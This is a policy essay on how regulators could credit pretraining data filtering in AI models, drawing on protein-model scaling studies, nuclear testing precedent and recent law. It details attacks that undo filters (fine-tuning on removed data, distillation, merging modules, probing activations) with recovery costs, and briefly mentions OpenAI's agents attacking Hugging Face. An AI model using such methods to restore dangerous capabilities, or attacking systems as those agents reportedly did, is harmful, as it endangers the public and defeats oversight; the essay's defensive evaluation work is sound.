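The most detailed study of model size uses protein language models, which read sequences of amino acids instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens by predicting amino acids that had been hidden from it.

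The researchers compared an unfiltered model with four levels of filtering:

| Material removed | Share of training sequences |
|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 4.8% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

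They trained the 3-billion-weight model only without a filter and with the two broadest filters.

One test measured how well the models predicted hidden amino acids in viral proteins. Another compared their predictions of how mutations would affect a protein with laboratory measurements. The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins. The error is in nats, a standard unit of prediction error. An increase of 0.173 means the model gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average.

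| Model size (weights) | Increase in error on viral proteins | Change in correlation with measured mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

On the first test, the filter harmed performance on viral tasks more with each increase in model size. On the mutation test, it made no statistically clear difference in models below 650 million weights, so a developer that ran this test only on its small models would have concluded that the filter did nothing. Error on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any size.

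However, the effect varied widely across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the measured damage in the 3-billion-weight model. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses better than any other viral family, so the filter had more ability to remove. On influenza A, filtering made almost no difference at 650 million weights. A regulator relying on an average over all viruses could therefore credit a filter with protection against a virus on which it had little effect.

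Broader filters worked better, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and had only 1.6 times the effect. Removing some viral families also did little to the models' performance on the families that remained. This suggests that data on related families cannot easily make up for a missing one, which is encouraging for filtering. It also means that if the filter overlooks a family, removing the others does little to limit the models' performance on it.

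#### The cost of restoring the ability

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filters had removed, and recorded when each model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart. They tested the models only at intervals, so each cost is a range. The costs are for the broadest filter and for the group of viral proteins on which the models took longest to catch up, and they assume a rental price of $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor.

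| Model size (weights) | Computing cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

The most expensive recovery took no more than 20 processor-hours. Restoring the 3-billion-weight model's ability to predict mutation effects cost less, about $16 to $23, and restoring the 650-million-weight model's performance on human-infecting viruses cost less than $2. These figures exclude the work of finding the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

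The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also stopped pretraining at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original models of this design. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have made it larger. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and no established scale converts that skill into a risk of harm.

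#### What the Evo 2 experiment lacked

An earlier experiment used Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses, then tested it on 12 viral genomes it had not seen.

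The test measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Fine-tuning lowered the median on the unseen genomes from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, but with only 12 genomes, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions could be due to chance.

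The attacked model could also identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, although its training data did not include that virus's genome. Given one such mutation and one without that effect, it would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80% for a specialised tool.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning restored some ability, but without an unfiltered twin for comparison, it can't show how much of the filter's effect the attack undid. If a twin would have scored 60%, the attack undid almost all of the effect, but if it would have scored 80%, most of the effect remained. The researchers also had to shorten the passages the model could read, which may have made the attack look weaker than it could have been.

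### Why the two studies disagree about recovery

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share. The share is a simple ratio:

recovery share = tokens needed for recovery ÷ tokens used in pretraining

In the protein study, recovery took about 0.08% to 0.12% of the pretraining tokens at 150 million weights, 0.29% to 0.33% at 650 million, and 0.25% to 0.42% at 3 billion. The share clearly rose between the first two sizes, but the last two ranges overlap, so it is unclear whether it kept rising.

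Much of the disagreement may come from the ratio's denominator, the amount of pretraining data. The protein models all had the same amount, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. As the protein models grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion weights, their recovery tokens rose two- to fivefold. If their pretraining data had also grown 20-fold and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen by a factor of 4 to 10.

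This explanation is plausible but unproven, because more pretraining would probably have changed the number of recovery tokens too. At 650 million weights, the broadest filter's effect more than doubled between 25,000 and 150,000 steps of pretraining. The studies also used different kinds of model and removed different subjects. A regulator could settle the question by having someone train the same models twice, once with a fixed amount of data and once with an amount that grows with model size.

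The attacker's total cost matters more to a decision about credit than the share does. A larger model costs more to train per token, so recovering the ability can become more expensive even as the share falls.

The cost is also hard to extrapolate. If it keeps rising in proportion to size, restoring a protein model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. The steepest trend that fits the cost ranges for models with 150 million to 3 billion weights gives about $70,000. A claim that the attacker needs at least $50,000 would be true only on the steeper projection.

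### A rule for scaling up

Nuclear regulators rely on validated computer programs to apply results from a small test loop to a full-size plant. AI developers have no comparable program for dangerous capabilities, but a fitted trend could do a small part of that job if it predicted new results correctly.

A regulator could require the developer to train filtered and unfiltered models at four or more sizes, using the same filter and the same ratio of data to weights as the planned model. From these results, the developer would predict the filter's effect and the effort needed to restore the missing ability at the next size up, and give the prediction to the regulator before training that model. If results from models with 1 to 16 billion weights correctly predicted the result at 64 billion, the trend would have held over a fourfold increase in size. That would be some reason to trust it at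 250 billion, but not at several trillion.

Trends can also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through a filter, or from examples that a search tool supplies. There is a hint of the first problem in the protein study, where larger filtered models improved more with each step of fine-tuning. They took longer to recover only because they had a larger gap to close.

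The developer should therefore still attack the full-size model. This can be feasible even where training a full-size twin is not, because a twin requires a complete second training run, whereas the 3-billion-weight protein models recovered after training on less than half a percent as many tokens as in pretraining. The small models with twins would provide evidence that the filter causes the inability, and the attack on the full-size model would test whether that model stays below the danger level.

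That attack must be long enough. O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attack in *Deep Ignorance* at 305 million tokens, while the 3-billion-weight protein models needed roughly 800 million to 1.3 billion. Amino acids and words are not equivalent, but the comparison is a reason not to treat 305 million tokens as the upper limit for larger models.

### Changes that can undo a finding

Developers often keep a model's name when they change its weights. The UK AI Security Institute tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The institute reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. On one range, successes rose from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A regulator should therefore credit an exact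 set of weights and the tools the developer tested with it, not a product name.

#### More training data

New data can restore a capability even if it contains nothing on the forbidden subject. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the model's original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests.

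The unfiltered model also improved when trained on the same data, so the filter still made a difference. But a regulator that uses an absolute danger level cares about how good the filtered model has become. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models had withstood fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, but that was probably a much easier test because the text did not teach the skill the exam measured.

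Other additions are less worrying. *Evo 2 - Microviridae*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a version of Evo 2 trained further on a family of viruses that infect bacteria. The control model in Black and colleagues' experiment had also trained on viruses of bacteria, and it did no better than guessing at identifying immune-escape mutations. That result would justify a limited retest of such a version, although it would not prove that every capability was unchanged.

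#### Distillation and merging

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can bring back knowledge that the developer filtered out. Screening those outputs for keywords may not be enough, because an answer can teach a method without using any of the listed terms. A developer that distils from an unfiltered model should have to repeat all the tests.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and can restore a capability without any training. Roland and colleagues demonstrated something close to this with their removable modules. As they gradually increased a module's contribution from zero to full, the missing capability returned to the level of an ordinary model. If someone published a compatible module for an open-weight model, recovering the capability could therefore require only a download.

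#### New tools and better elicitation

A developer who adds a search tool or document library would have to repeat the tests of the complete system, but not the comparison with the twin.

Tools can also make the attack easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI models which write and run code can help people remove the safeguards from open-weight biology models. The attacker then needs less skill to carry out the same fine-tuning, so the missing ability becomes easier to recover even though the filtered model has not changed.

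Better elicitation can expose an ability that earlier tests missed. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that the internal activations of filtered genome models may already carry information useful for dangerous tasks. A simple statistical model could extract it without changing the genome models' weights. Anyone can make such a discovery, so the developer's list of changes would not include it.

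### Which changes should require a retest

Nuclear plants change too. Under section 50.59 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, in the form the NRC adopted in 1999, an operator needs the agency's approval before changing a plant only if the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria.

Four of the criteria apply if a change would more than minimally increase the frequency of accidents, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two more apply if the change could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new kind of result. The others apply if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, or if the operator departs from the evaluation method used in its safety analysis. The operator has to write down why a change meets none of the criteria, keep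 the record, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

These rules are useful because they base review on how a change affects the safety analysis rather than on its size. A change that opens a new path to an accident needs approval even if it is small, and an expensive change that leaves the safety analysis intact doesn't. The criterion about methods would also be valuable for AI, because a developer that replaced a demanding virology test with an easier one would have changed the basis for its credit even if the model stayed the same.

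The following scheme applies that idea to filtered models. It is a proposal and not an existing requirement.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Training on data that has not passed the original filter | Full retest |
| Distillation from a model that has the capability | Full retest |
| Merging, or adding a module from another model | Full retest |
| Training on new data that has passed the filter | Partial retest: capability tests and the strongest known attack |
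| New search, document or agent tools | Partial retest: the complete system |
| A better elicitation method or a cheaper attack | Partial retest: the new method on the existing weights |
| A change that cannot affect what the model knows or can reach, such as a new billing system | Written justification |

The developer should run a full retest if the results of a partial one come close to the danger level or differ clearly from the earlier results. The developer should compare each version with the last one that passed a full retest. Otherwise, ten small changes could each seem harmless but together take the model far from the version the regulator approved.

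AI developers should have less freedom than nuclear operators to rely on written justifications. An engineer can often calculate how a new valve will affect the flow of water, but nobody could have calculated that measurements of non-viral proteins would close 63% of a gap on viral ones. Any change to the weights should lead to at least a partial retest by default.

Repeated testing can be quick. OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that testers had already found on GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could keep a similar collection of fine-tuning attacks and run it on each new version. This would catch old weaknesses that returned, but testers would still have to look for new ones.

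### How quickly a found inability can expire

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which has stronger security than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, while the later GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

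The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The results show a large difference between one model and its successor, but they do not establish that the models could break into a well-defended company, because the range had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

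Tests of individual skills gave little warning. The security company Irregular had also compared the two models, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

A model has to complete many steps in a row to break into a whole network, so small improvements in each step can add up. A model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time will complete 30 steps in a row about 16% of the time. At 99%, it will do so about 74% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and models can retry, but they show how a developer that tracked only individual skills could miss the point at which a found inability disappeared.

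OpenAI's own assessment also changed. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical", which covers models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" for the next model, Astra, based on preliminary tests. The finding about Sol may still have been correct, but it would have been a mistake to assume that it also applied to Astra.

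Forecasts of the rate of progress have also needed quick revision. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Suppose a model can complete tasks one-third as long as those considered dangerous. Its successors would reach the dangerous length in about 13 months on the November estimate, or about 7 on the February one.

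### Whether a designed inability lasts longer

Clymer and colleagues expected the removal of knowledge to stay useful for longer than failed tests, and the experiments on size partly support them.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on unfiltered data and some on data with all viral proteins removed. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between the models' predictions and the measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, about 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally, so the filter slowed improvement on the viral task with little effect elsewhere.

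The filter did not stop that progress. If filtered models keep improving as they get larger, they may eventually cross an absolute danger level even as they fall further behind their unfiltered twins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. At the lower end, the filter would delay the crossing for a long time, but at the upper end it might delay it by only one or two generations of models.

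The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is also limited because breaking into networks depends heavily on programming and planning, which developers want their models to do well. A filter that removed enough material to prevent cyberattacks might ruin the model for ordinary software work. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers from the training data of some of their models, but they measured how well the models predicted such papers, not whether the models could carry out an attack. Virology remains a better candidate for a lasting designed inability because more of it depends on specialised facts.

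None of these studies followed a filtered model through several commercial versions, with new post-training data and tools at each step. They support the expectation that filtering will still work when a developer trains a larger model on data filtered in the same way. They give much less reason to expect that undoing the filter will stay difficult, because the difficulty also depends on processors, published methods and the help attackers can get from other models.

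### Setting an expiry date

Credit should lapse on a fixed date even if the developer reports no changes. The regulator could base the date on how far the recovery cost supported by the tests exceeds the attacker's budget, and on how fast it expects that cost to fall:

credit period = halving time × log₂(supported recovery cost ÷ attacker's budget)

Suppose the tests support a recovery cost of $400,000, the specified attacker has $100,000, and the cost halves every six months. The cost would fall to $100,000 after a year, so the credit should last no longer than that. If the cost halves every three months, the credit should last six months.

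The halving time is the weakest part of this calculation, since none of these experiments measured it for filtered models. The regulator could estimate it by repeating the same attack on the same weights every few months with the best methods then available. Until it has those measurements, it should choose a short period. It should also end the credit early if someone demonstrates an attack that needs fewer resources.

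Progress in open-weight models is another reason to grant credit for short periods. In 2025, the best of them trailed the most capable models by 6 to 10 months in cyber tests, and AISI has since found smaller gaps. A tool that only a few companies control when the regulator grants credit could be available to any attacker before an annual review.

If the filtered model itself has open weights, an expiry date has little effect, so the margin at release has to cover the model's whole useful life. If attackers might use the model for five years and the recovery cost halves every year, the recovery cost at release must be 32 times the attacker's budget. For an attacker with $100,000, the developer would have to provide evidence that recovery would cost $3.2 million at release.

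## Who should run the tests

A developer that must show its model would cost $3.2 million to break wants the attack that measures this cost to fail. But it also holds the weights and training data, and it employs the engineers who know the model best. A regulator loses much of that knowledge if it excludes the developer from the testing, but has to trust an interested party if it leaves all the testing to the developer.

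The testers' effort affects the result more here than in most safety tests. A crash-test laboratory gets about the same result whether or not it wants the car to do well, because it drives the car into a wall at a fixed speed. But an attack team that would be happy to fail can stop searching early, and its report may look much like that of a team that tried everything.

### Five arrangements

The developer could run the tests alone, or run them under written quality rules while outsiders audit its compliance. It could also hire an outside evaluator. A stricter regulator could accept results only from accredited laboratories, which an official body has examined and can suspend. Or a government body could itself attack the model, much as the UK AI Security Institute tests models for cyber capabilities.

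The ratings below are judgements, and a good private evaluator could easily do better than a badly run public one.

| Who tests | Access to weights and training data | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Complete | High in machine learning, uneven in subjects such as virology | None | Few people know the details, but the developer can also hide bad results | Cheapest and fastest |
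| Developer under audited quality rules | Complete for the developer, records for the auditor | As above | Low for the attack, higher for the records | A few more people | Some extra cost and delay |
| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Can be high, but teams are small | Limited, because the developer is the client | Depends on the evaluator's own security | A fee, and time to arrange access |
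| Accredited laboratory | Whatever the accreditation rules guarantee | The accrediting body checks it | Good if the regulator assigns the laboratory | The accrediting body can inspect it | Slow to set up, then predictable |
| Government body | Whatever the law or an agreement provides | High if it can recruit | Good towards developers, less certain towards politicians | Can hold classified material | Public expense, with possible queues |

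OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss is a good argument for involving developers, because few outsiders have comparable training methods and equipment. It also shows the weakness of leaving the test to them, because OpenAI did not try the attack most relevant to crediting its filter, which was to train the model on the documents the filter had removed. An outside team with a regulator's backing could have insisted on that attack.

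Outsiders can run the tests only if they have enough access. Tse and colleagues consider full access to the weights and internal states necessary for auditing an open-weight model. Testers who can only exchange text with the model can establish a minimum for what a modified copy could do, but not a maximum. In addition to the weights, testers of a designed inability need the raw data and the documents that the filter removed, so that they can measure the filter's miss rate and attack the model with the best available text.

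Developers can give vetted outsiders early access without publishing anything. The Chinese company Z.AI, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI (Tse and colleagues' organisation), let security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings before it released the weights. This limited the risk of a leak, but Z.AI still chose its own testers.

A developer that chooses and pays its testers has influence over them even if it never asks for a favourable result, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to avoid seeming difficult. The regulator could remove much of that pressure by assigning the evaluator and setting the fee, while still billing the developer. Accreditation would also help if it required testing teams to pass the skill checks that use models with hidden or missing capabilities.

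### How the nuclear industry divides the work

The applicant for a new reactor, rather than the NRC, normally plans and pays for the tests of the reactor's safety features. It runs the tests itself or hires someone to do so. It also pays for the time NRC staff spend reviewing its application.

The applicant must work under a quality-assurance programme, a set of procedures to ensure that results are traceable and that people follow the plan. The NRC advises designers to agree early about when they will submit this programme for approval. Appendix B to Part 50 contains the main requirements. Engineers must follow written test procedures that include the acceptance limits, and they must keep records of the results. The people who check quality need enough authority and freedom from cost and schedule pressures to report problems. Auditors may not audit work they are directly responsible for.

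An AI developer could follow similar rules without much difficulty. It would record which version of the filter it ran on which data, register each attack before starting it, and keep the results of every run. This would prevent it from repeating an attack with different settings and reporting only the runs in which the attack failed. But quality rules do little to make testers inventive, and a team can follow its procedure perfectly without ever thinking of rescaling the weights.

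The NRC sometimes runs its own tests as well. In January 1992, its staff were pressing Westinghouse to test the AP600 at full height and pressure, but they also wanted separate experiments under the NRC's control. Taylor (1992), in *Need for NRC-Sponsored Confirmatory Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Design*, explained that the agency used its own computer programs to audit Westinghouse's analysis. But it had no measurements from a complete system with the AP600's passive features to check those programs against, so the audit could have missed unexpected interactions between the systems.

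Sharing Westinghouse's low-pressure loop in Oregon initially looked cheapest, but the commissioners would have had to waive legal restrictions on conflicts of interest, and Westinghouse's own tests might have kept the loop busy for too long. The staff decided instead to build a separate small loop for about $2 million. For the high-pressure tests, they estimated that modifying a Japanese facility could cost up to $5 million, while a new American one would need another $18 million to $20 million. But the Japanese facility had a different arrangement of pipes, and Westinghouse worried that using it would reveal design secrets to a country developing competing reactors.

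The NRC staff warned that some results might arrive after the agency had certified the design. They considered this acceptable because the tests would confirm a safety margin that the agency had already judged adequate. An AI regulator could likewise accept late results for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since it can withdraw credit if a later attack succeeds. For an open-weight model, the regulator has to finish its own attack before the release.

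AI testing could be divided much as nuclear testing is, although no nuclear rule provides for this. The developer would train the twins and the series of smaller models, because it has the data and software. Outsiders would plant documents in the raw data to measure the miss rate, and write exam questions that the developer never sees. An independent team would attack the finished model. The regulator would repeat some of the tests, and commission its own where safeguards depend on each other, as filtering and circuit breaking did in *Deep Ignorance*. The computing for attacks on small models costs little, so expense is a poor reason to skip them.

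### When one company supplied the guards and the attackers

The NRC's physical security tests are a closer precedent for an AI attack than its test loops are, because the results of the security tests depend on how hard people try. In a *force-on-force exercise*, a mock attack team tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radioactive material, and the plant's guards try to stop it.

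Before 2001, the mock attackers were usually guards from the plant being tested or from other plants, sometimes joined by police officers. The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then ran trials of a tougher version. In those trials, the mock attackers did not always perform like a well-trained force, according to *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), a report by the agency's Office of the Inspector General.

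The NRC's staff considered creating their own attack force, but they would have had to recruit 40 people and would have missed the October 2004 deadline. The commissioners instead asked the industry to provide a trained team to attack plants across the country. Industry representatives had opposed a single team because they feared it would become more skilled with practice than the attackers that plants were required to repel. AI developers might object to a permanent attack team for the same reason. For an AI regulator, though, that improvement would be a reason to have a permanent team, because real attackers also learn from one model to the next.

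The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the plants. In *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Wells (2004) said this raised questions about the attack force's independence. He also described an investigation that found indications that Wackenhut guards might have cheated in exercises at a government nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The allegations included studying the attack plans in advance, disabling the sensors that recorded when someone had shot them, and putting extra guards on duty.

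The NRC responded to a complaint about the conflict of interest by writing that it had told its staff to make sure Wackenhut separated the attack team from the guard business. The team's manager began reporting directly to the chief executive instead of the head of the guard business. Wackenhut also recruited attackers from rival companies, and nobody attacked the plant where they normally worked.

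The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged these steps reasonable and thought that NRC inspectors watching the exercises could probably detect irregularities. But the NRC had no power to enforce these voluntary commitments, and nobody could guarantee that information would not pass between the two parts of the company. The trade association had to rely on the chief executive's assurance about the new reporting line. In March 2006, the manager of the attack team moved to another job at Wackenhut.

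The inspector general also found that the staff had left a workable alternative off the list they gave the commissioners. In June 2003, the Department of Energy had offered to provide an attack team. But few organisations had the necessary experience, and the department would probably have hired the team from a Wackenhut subsidiary, although one that guarded no commercial plants. Similarly, few people can both train large AI models and judge dangerous biology, and many of them may have worked for an AI developer or hope to.

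Information also leaked in ordinary ways. GAO staff who watched three inspections saw a plant employee gesture during a safety check in a way that may have revealed the attackers' targets to the guards. Before another exercise, guards could see the attackers taking up their positions. The exercises still exposed weaknesses. At one site, attackers entered the protected area in all three mock attacks. The operator spent another $37 million on security over the next six months and then passed a repeat inspection.

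This experience suggests that, in AI tests, the regulator should appoint the attackers and be able to enforce their separation from the developer. The developer should not know the questions or the attack in advance, or be able to prepare a special copy of the model for the test. Since 2000, the NRC has not let plants add guards for an exercise unless they make the increase part of their security plan. An AI regulator can do the equivalent by checking that the weights the developer later uses or releases have the same digital fingerprint as the weights the testers attacked.

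### What the law asks for now

Bengio and colleagues report that managing the risks from advanced AI is still mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law. They count 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025.

The European Union has gone furthest on the tests themselves. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of open models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers that sign the code commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic misusers could do. They also commit to bringing in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe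 enough or they cannot find anyone qualified.

The AI Act requires developers to document where their training data came from and how they filtered it, and the EU's AI Office can ask for that documentation. This helps officials check a developer's description of its filter, but the requirement does not give outside evaluators a right to inspect the unreleased data or the documents the filter removed.

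California's SB 53, also from 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer could comply by reporting that none were. The law sets no standard for elicitation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, all of which concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

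None of the three 2025 measures (the EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act), as first adopted, states when a regulator should credit a designed inability. The EU code comes closest, because it lists training-data filtering among the safeguards a developer may use. A developer could cite its filter when arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the code does not specify what evidence would justify removing another safeguard in return.

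California has since passed two laws on AI auditing, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the verification organisations as bodies that can assess AI systems and models.

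Xinhua reports that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could use such an assessment to confirm that a developer ran its filter as described, which would support the first premise of an inability claim. It would not establish what resources an attacker would need to restore the capability. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is fair, but it also points to a weakness, because companies usually pay the accountants who audit them.

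The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability. California's decisions may still shape rules elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes this argument about how the state puts SB 53 into practice. If the state later writes technical standards for its auditors, it could add fine-tuning attacks to their work.

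### Tests that need dangerous material

The strongest test of a virology filter would use the texts that the filter was meant to remove. The testers would also need experts who know the steps at which real weapons programmes fail. The test would therefore bring together hazardous documents, a list of the most useful ones and a model trained on them. Anyone who stole them might gain more than from stealing the original model.

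Government laboratories whose staff have security clearances are a good choice to run the tests. They can hold classified information, and their experts may know about hazards that no public benchmark covers. They also have guards and secure computers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security programme similarly keeps the details of the design basis threat secret and requires mock attackers to pass security checks.

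An agency with the authority to do this work may not have enough people for it. In 2004, the NRC had to review new security plans for all 65 nuclear power sites. Its staff expected this to take two years, but the agency allowed six months. It assigned 20 of its own employees and borrowed 20 more from a Department of Energy laboratory in Idaho. Wells called the result largely a paper review, because reviewers generally did not visit the plants. The 12 plans that GAO examined consisted almost entirely of standard wording and did not specify where the guards would be stationed.

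An AI agency with too few engineers would probably fall back on reading developers' reports in the same way. Buhl and colleagues think regulators and developers both still have to build the ability to review safety cases. Governments also compete with AI companies for staff, and a long queue for testing would pressure the agency to shorten each test.

A government may also want a particular answer. It might favour a national company over foreign competitors, or want a model for its own armed forces. It could delay a bad result before an election. The NRC's critics have complained that the president's deadlines for reactor approvals weaken the agency's independence. A foreign developer that handed over unreleased weights would also have to trust another state not to copy them, a worry much like Westinghouse's fear of revealing its design in Japan.

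Dividing the attack between private evaluators and the government laboratory could limit these problems. The evaluators could develop it on a harmless subject and give the laboratory the software and settings. The laboratory would then run the attack with the hazardous texts, keep the modified weights in a sealed facility, and send the regulator only the scores and a record of what it did. Fewer people would handle dangerous material, and the laboratory would need fewer machine-learning engineers. However, an attack tuned on a harmless subject may work less well on the hazardous one, so the laboratory would still need enough skill to adjust it.

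### Contact between a developer's staff and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators depend on conversations with the developer's employees, who know which tests were disappointing and which data is missing. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 partly concerned how much such employees may share.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

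The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

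The public statements do not settle who is right, because OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail. A developer has legitimate secrets, including information that would help someone steal its weights or attack its systems. But if employees are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, their safest course is to say little, and the evaluator may never learn which test to run.

A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by setting the disclosure rules before testing begins. The developer would list the few subjects that need special handling and name the evaluators cleared to discuss them. Employees could answer questions on everything else without asking permission each time. If the developer objected to a disclosure, an official outside the company would decide whether the disclosure broke the rules. The regulator should also be able to interview staff without managers present,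 because a developer that controls every conversation can limit what the evaluator finds out.

### Publication and challenge

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a test was any good. The NRC does not publish the results of its force-on-force exercises because they could help terrorists. GAO observed that withholding this and other security information had made it difficult for the agency to ease public concerns. In 2004, Wells reported that even the NRC's regional offices and the plants could not use the agency's database of security problems and their solutions.

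Much of an AI test can be public without helping an attacker. The regulator could publish the exact claim being tested, the access and budget the testers had, who chose and paid them, the scores before and after the attack, and whether performance was still rising when they stopped. It could withhold the training texts, the detailed settings and any modified weights. Other developers who use the same kind of filter should receive a fuller account in confidence, because a method that breaks one filter may break theirs.

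Open publication has already improved the evidence about data filtering. Because O'Brien and colleagues released their models, Rosati and colleagues could dispute the reported resistance to fine-tuning with their own experiment, which other researchers can now check. Outside researchers could not run such experiments on a model available only through a chat window.

For models that stay private, the regulator could keep a secure copy of the credited weights and accept proposals for attacks. To screen out weak proposals, it could ask challengers to demonstrate their method first on a small public model trained on filtered data. The regulator's own testers would then try the method on the private model. Competitors should be allowed to take part, because their motives matter little once an independent team can reproduce the attack.

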